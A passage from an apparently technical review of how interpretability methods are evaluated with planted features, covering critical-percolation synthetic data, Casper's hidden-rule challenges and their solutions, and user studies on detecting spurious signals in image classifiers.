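These networks had memorised the secrets, so the low numbers in the last column are failures of the search. Near misses probably make the search harder because they train the network to give a low output until every bit is right, so the output doesn't rise as the search gets closer. Anyone who tested the methods only without near misses, or only on one hidden layer, would have greatly overestimated them. But the experiment does not show that other approaches would fail, because these methods had a limited computing budget and search for inputs instead of explaining how the network works.

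### What planted data usually lack

In the 8×8 example, the block is either present or absent. It appears in half the images, is unrelated to any other feature, and always adds the same amount to the same pixels. A method tested on it therefore has no opportunity to make several mistakes that ordinary data invite:

- **Hierarchy:** a method may report a specific feature and lose the general one it belongs to. Larger SAEs often split one broad latent into several narrower ones.
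- **Correlation:** if two features usually occur together, a method may merge them.
- **Unequal frequencies:** a method may find the common features and miss the rare ones.
- **Curved structure:** a method that looks for separate directions may break a circle, such as the one that networks use for modular addition, into many pieces.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between using realistic data and knowing the correct answer. It provides synthetic tables for testing attribution methods, but says a gap between these tables and real data is likely. It recommends developing methods on synthetic data and then testing them with people on real data.

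### Data from critical percolation

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, tried to make planted data more realistic while keeping its features known. Percolation theory studies grids in which each site is occupied at random with the same probability, and neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. Above a critical probability, an infinite cluster appears. Exactly at that probability, clusters come in all sizes, and in a grid with many dimensions the number of clusters of size $s$ is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$. Clusters of 100 points are therefore about 316 times as common as clusters of 1,000. Each cluster has a branching, fractal shape that is effectively four-dimensional, however many dimensions such a grid has.

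Each occupied site is one data point. The planted features are latent variables that describe how the points group together:

1. Give every point its own latent variable.
2. Link neighbouring points one pair at a time, in random order.
3. Whenever a link joins two groups, create a new latent variable that covers all the points in both.
4. Give every latent variable a random value from a standard normal distribution.

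The network receives a point's coordinates and has to predict

$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d}}\sum_{i=0}^{d} z_i$$

where $z_0$ is the value of the widest latent variable that covers the point and $z_d$ is the value of the point's own. For example, take four points in a chain, A–B–C–D. If the links form in the order A–B, C–D, B–C, the latent variables cover {A, B}, then {C, D}, then all four points. The target for A is the sum of three values (for the whole chain, for {A, B} and for A alone) divided by $\sqrt 3$. A and B share two of their three values, while A and D share only one.

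Nobody can simulate a large grid in so many dimensions, so Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson generate the clusters directly. They set the cluster sizes by adding points one at a time. Each new point starts a cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one, with larger clusters more likely to gain it. To build a cluster, they arrange its points around a circle in random order and treat each as a separate group. They then repeatedly pick a random point, link it to a random point in the next group around the circle, and merge the two groups. They prove that this gives the right distribution of clusters, and it takes time almost proportional to the number of points. Finally, they place linked points a random step apart in space.

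They trained MLPs with residual connections on a single cluster of 200,000 points and on a dataset of 2 million points. They dropped clusters of fewer than 500 points from the larger dataset. The table gives the share of the target's variance that each model explained.

| Model | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Copying the nearest point's target | 0.94 | 0.86 |
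| MLP | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Linear probes predicted the latent variables' values more accurately from the MLP's activations than from the raw coordinates. The advantage was smaller for latent variables that cover many points, perhaps because a point's position already reveals its broad group. No layer was clearly better than the others, so the experiment provided no evidence that the network adds up the values from general to specific.

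The probing results show that the planted variables are easier to read from the activations than from the inputs, but not that the network uses them. The MLP was about as accurate as copying the nearest point's target, so it may just interpolate between nearby points. The probes did best on the hidden activations inside each block, which contain four times as many numbers as the block's input. Having more nonlinear functions of the input can make a linear probe more accurate even if the weights are random, so an untrained network would be a useful control. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson call the probing a proof of concept and say that confirming specific explanations would require interventions.

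The data also leave out combinations of features. A photograph can contain both a dog and a car, but each percolation point belongs to only one chain of nested groups. The researchers suggest testing whether SAEs split features on these data the way they do on language models. Similar splitting would be better evidence that the data are realistic than the statistical resemblance is.

### Tests with a hidden rule

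A researcher who knows the planted feature can keep changing the method's settings until the output looks right. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of resembling the feature by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Researchers can't tune a method this way on an ordinary network, where they don't know the features in advance. Knowing the planted feature also helps them choose a suitable method.

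Pearce and colleagues took their MNIST task from a 2023 challenge in which Stephen Casper trained two networks on hidden labelling rules and asked others to recover the rules. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he aimed to prevent researchers from choosing problems that suit their methods. The original MNIST network was a small CNN with 95.6% accuracy on test images. Its labelling rule used the total difference in pixel brightness between each image and one particular image of a 1. Images with a small or large difference were in class 1, and those in between were in class 0.

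Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, began with a principal component plot of a 200-neuron layer. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms. They then generated the input that most strongly activated each neuron. Many looked like a 1 or its negative, and the two groups of neurons that responded to these patterns matched the two arms. After some trial and error, they proposed that the network multiplies each image, pixel by pixel, by the target image minus 0.5, adds up the results, and assigns class 0 when the sum is in a middle range.

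This looks different from Casper's rule but is nearly equivalent. If every pixel $x_i$ of the image is 0 or 1, and the target's pixels $t_i$ are between 0 and 1, then

$$\sum_i |x_i - t_i| = \sum_i t_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(t_i - \tfrac12\right)$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so a middle range of one measure corresponds to a middle range of the other. The two measures differ only because some MNIST pixels are grey.

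The proposed rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their claim that 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should have had the same effect if this claim was right. Between 93% and 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

The test was not fully blind, because Casper had published the target image as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the image to identify the two arms. Someone else found the rule by experimenting with the network, without any interpretability method. Casper regrets giving the hint but is confident that the pair would have succeeded without it.

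The other network was a small transformer that received two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 112. Casper's rule computed a score $z$, starting from 0:

- Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
- Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
- Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
- Add 5.5 if $z$ is now below −3 and $x + y < 133$.

The label was 1 if the final score was at least 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this rule. They found that the network mostly memorised the shape of the two regions and output 1 when two learned filters were both on. An intervention test of this account preserved about 94% of the network's accuracy. They argued that nobody could read the rule from the weights because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted the solution with reservations.

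They had described the network fairly well, but they would have failed a test that required them to find the original rule. As Casper points out, understanding the network did not reveal the process that generated its data. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to learn new facts about the world by studying a network that predicts it.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* later explained the same transformer differently, describing neurons that push part or all of a row of the input grid towards one answer. The sum of four of these neurons matched 98.7% of the network's answers. But the author selected the four from 1,024 neurons and interpreted them after drawing the published rule's curves over their activations. The evidence about attention is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected nothing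 interesting in attention, and fixing all eight attention heads at their averages preserved 92.9% of the answers. Leaving two heads free raised this to 98.9%.

Public puzzles of this kind continued in 2026, but not all of them hide the rule. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, solvers know what task a small network performs, such as counting the different symbols in a list, and must work out how it does so. The puzzles are blind tests of whether people can find a mechanism, but they do not test whether people can discover an unexpected feature.

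### Readers who don't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how much it helps to know about planted signals in advance. They trained image networks to rely on a planted tag, stripe pattern or blurred background. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that classified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the network might rely on planted signals. The table gives the median ratings for networks that relied on these signals.

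| Explanation shown | Not told of possible signals | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Participants clearly rejected the network only when they both knew about the possible signals and saw how sensitive it was to named concepts. Someone has to name the feature beforehand, so this method can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to reveal a feature nobody suspected.

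The attribution maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. On dog photographs with the tag, gradient maps of such a network had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map showing only the tag, compared with 0.71 for a network that did rely on it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their example, random maps scored 0.965 and perfect ones scored 1. They instead trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether a network relied on a planted signal. Given attribution maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square and 83% when it was a stripe. The maps therefore contained information that people often can't see. But the classifier had learned from many networks that relied on the same signal,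 so it too had information about the signal in advance. Its success does not show that anyone could use the maps to find an unknown signal.

People can also miss a planted feature without an interpretability method to mislead them. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) generated pictures of two abstract animals built from eight blocks, which differ mainly in the position of their arms. They made colour and rotation predictive too, and trained a network on the pictures. Of thirty participants who looked at a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score, 83% recognised that arm position mattered, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Most participants correctly rejected two features that did not matter, so they were not just agreeing with every suggestion.

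*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of grid as a baseline for two interpretability methods. Counterfactuals show how a picture would have to change to alter the network's score. The other highlights image regions that match automatically discovered concepts. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements about whether a feature mattered, from 192 valid responses.

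| Shown | All five features | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

Counterfactuals helped people notice colour, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants concluded that the background mattered. Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures. The concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

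Sixt and colleagues also used judgement to decide which features were relevant. Changing only the background reversed 2.6% of the network's predictions, and changing only the blocks' shape reversed 3.9%. They counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant because shape shifted the score in a fairly consistent direction, while the background's effect was random.

They argue that a method that does poorly on these pictures would probably also do poorly on natural images with overlapping features. This is plausible for the concepts, because an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels can't show which of the two matters. The same is true of a face in a photograph. But some participants were confused because they expected the method to highlight only the relevant body part. Better instructions might fix that, so the score of 32% is weaker evidence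 about other images than the problem of overlapping features is.
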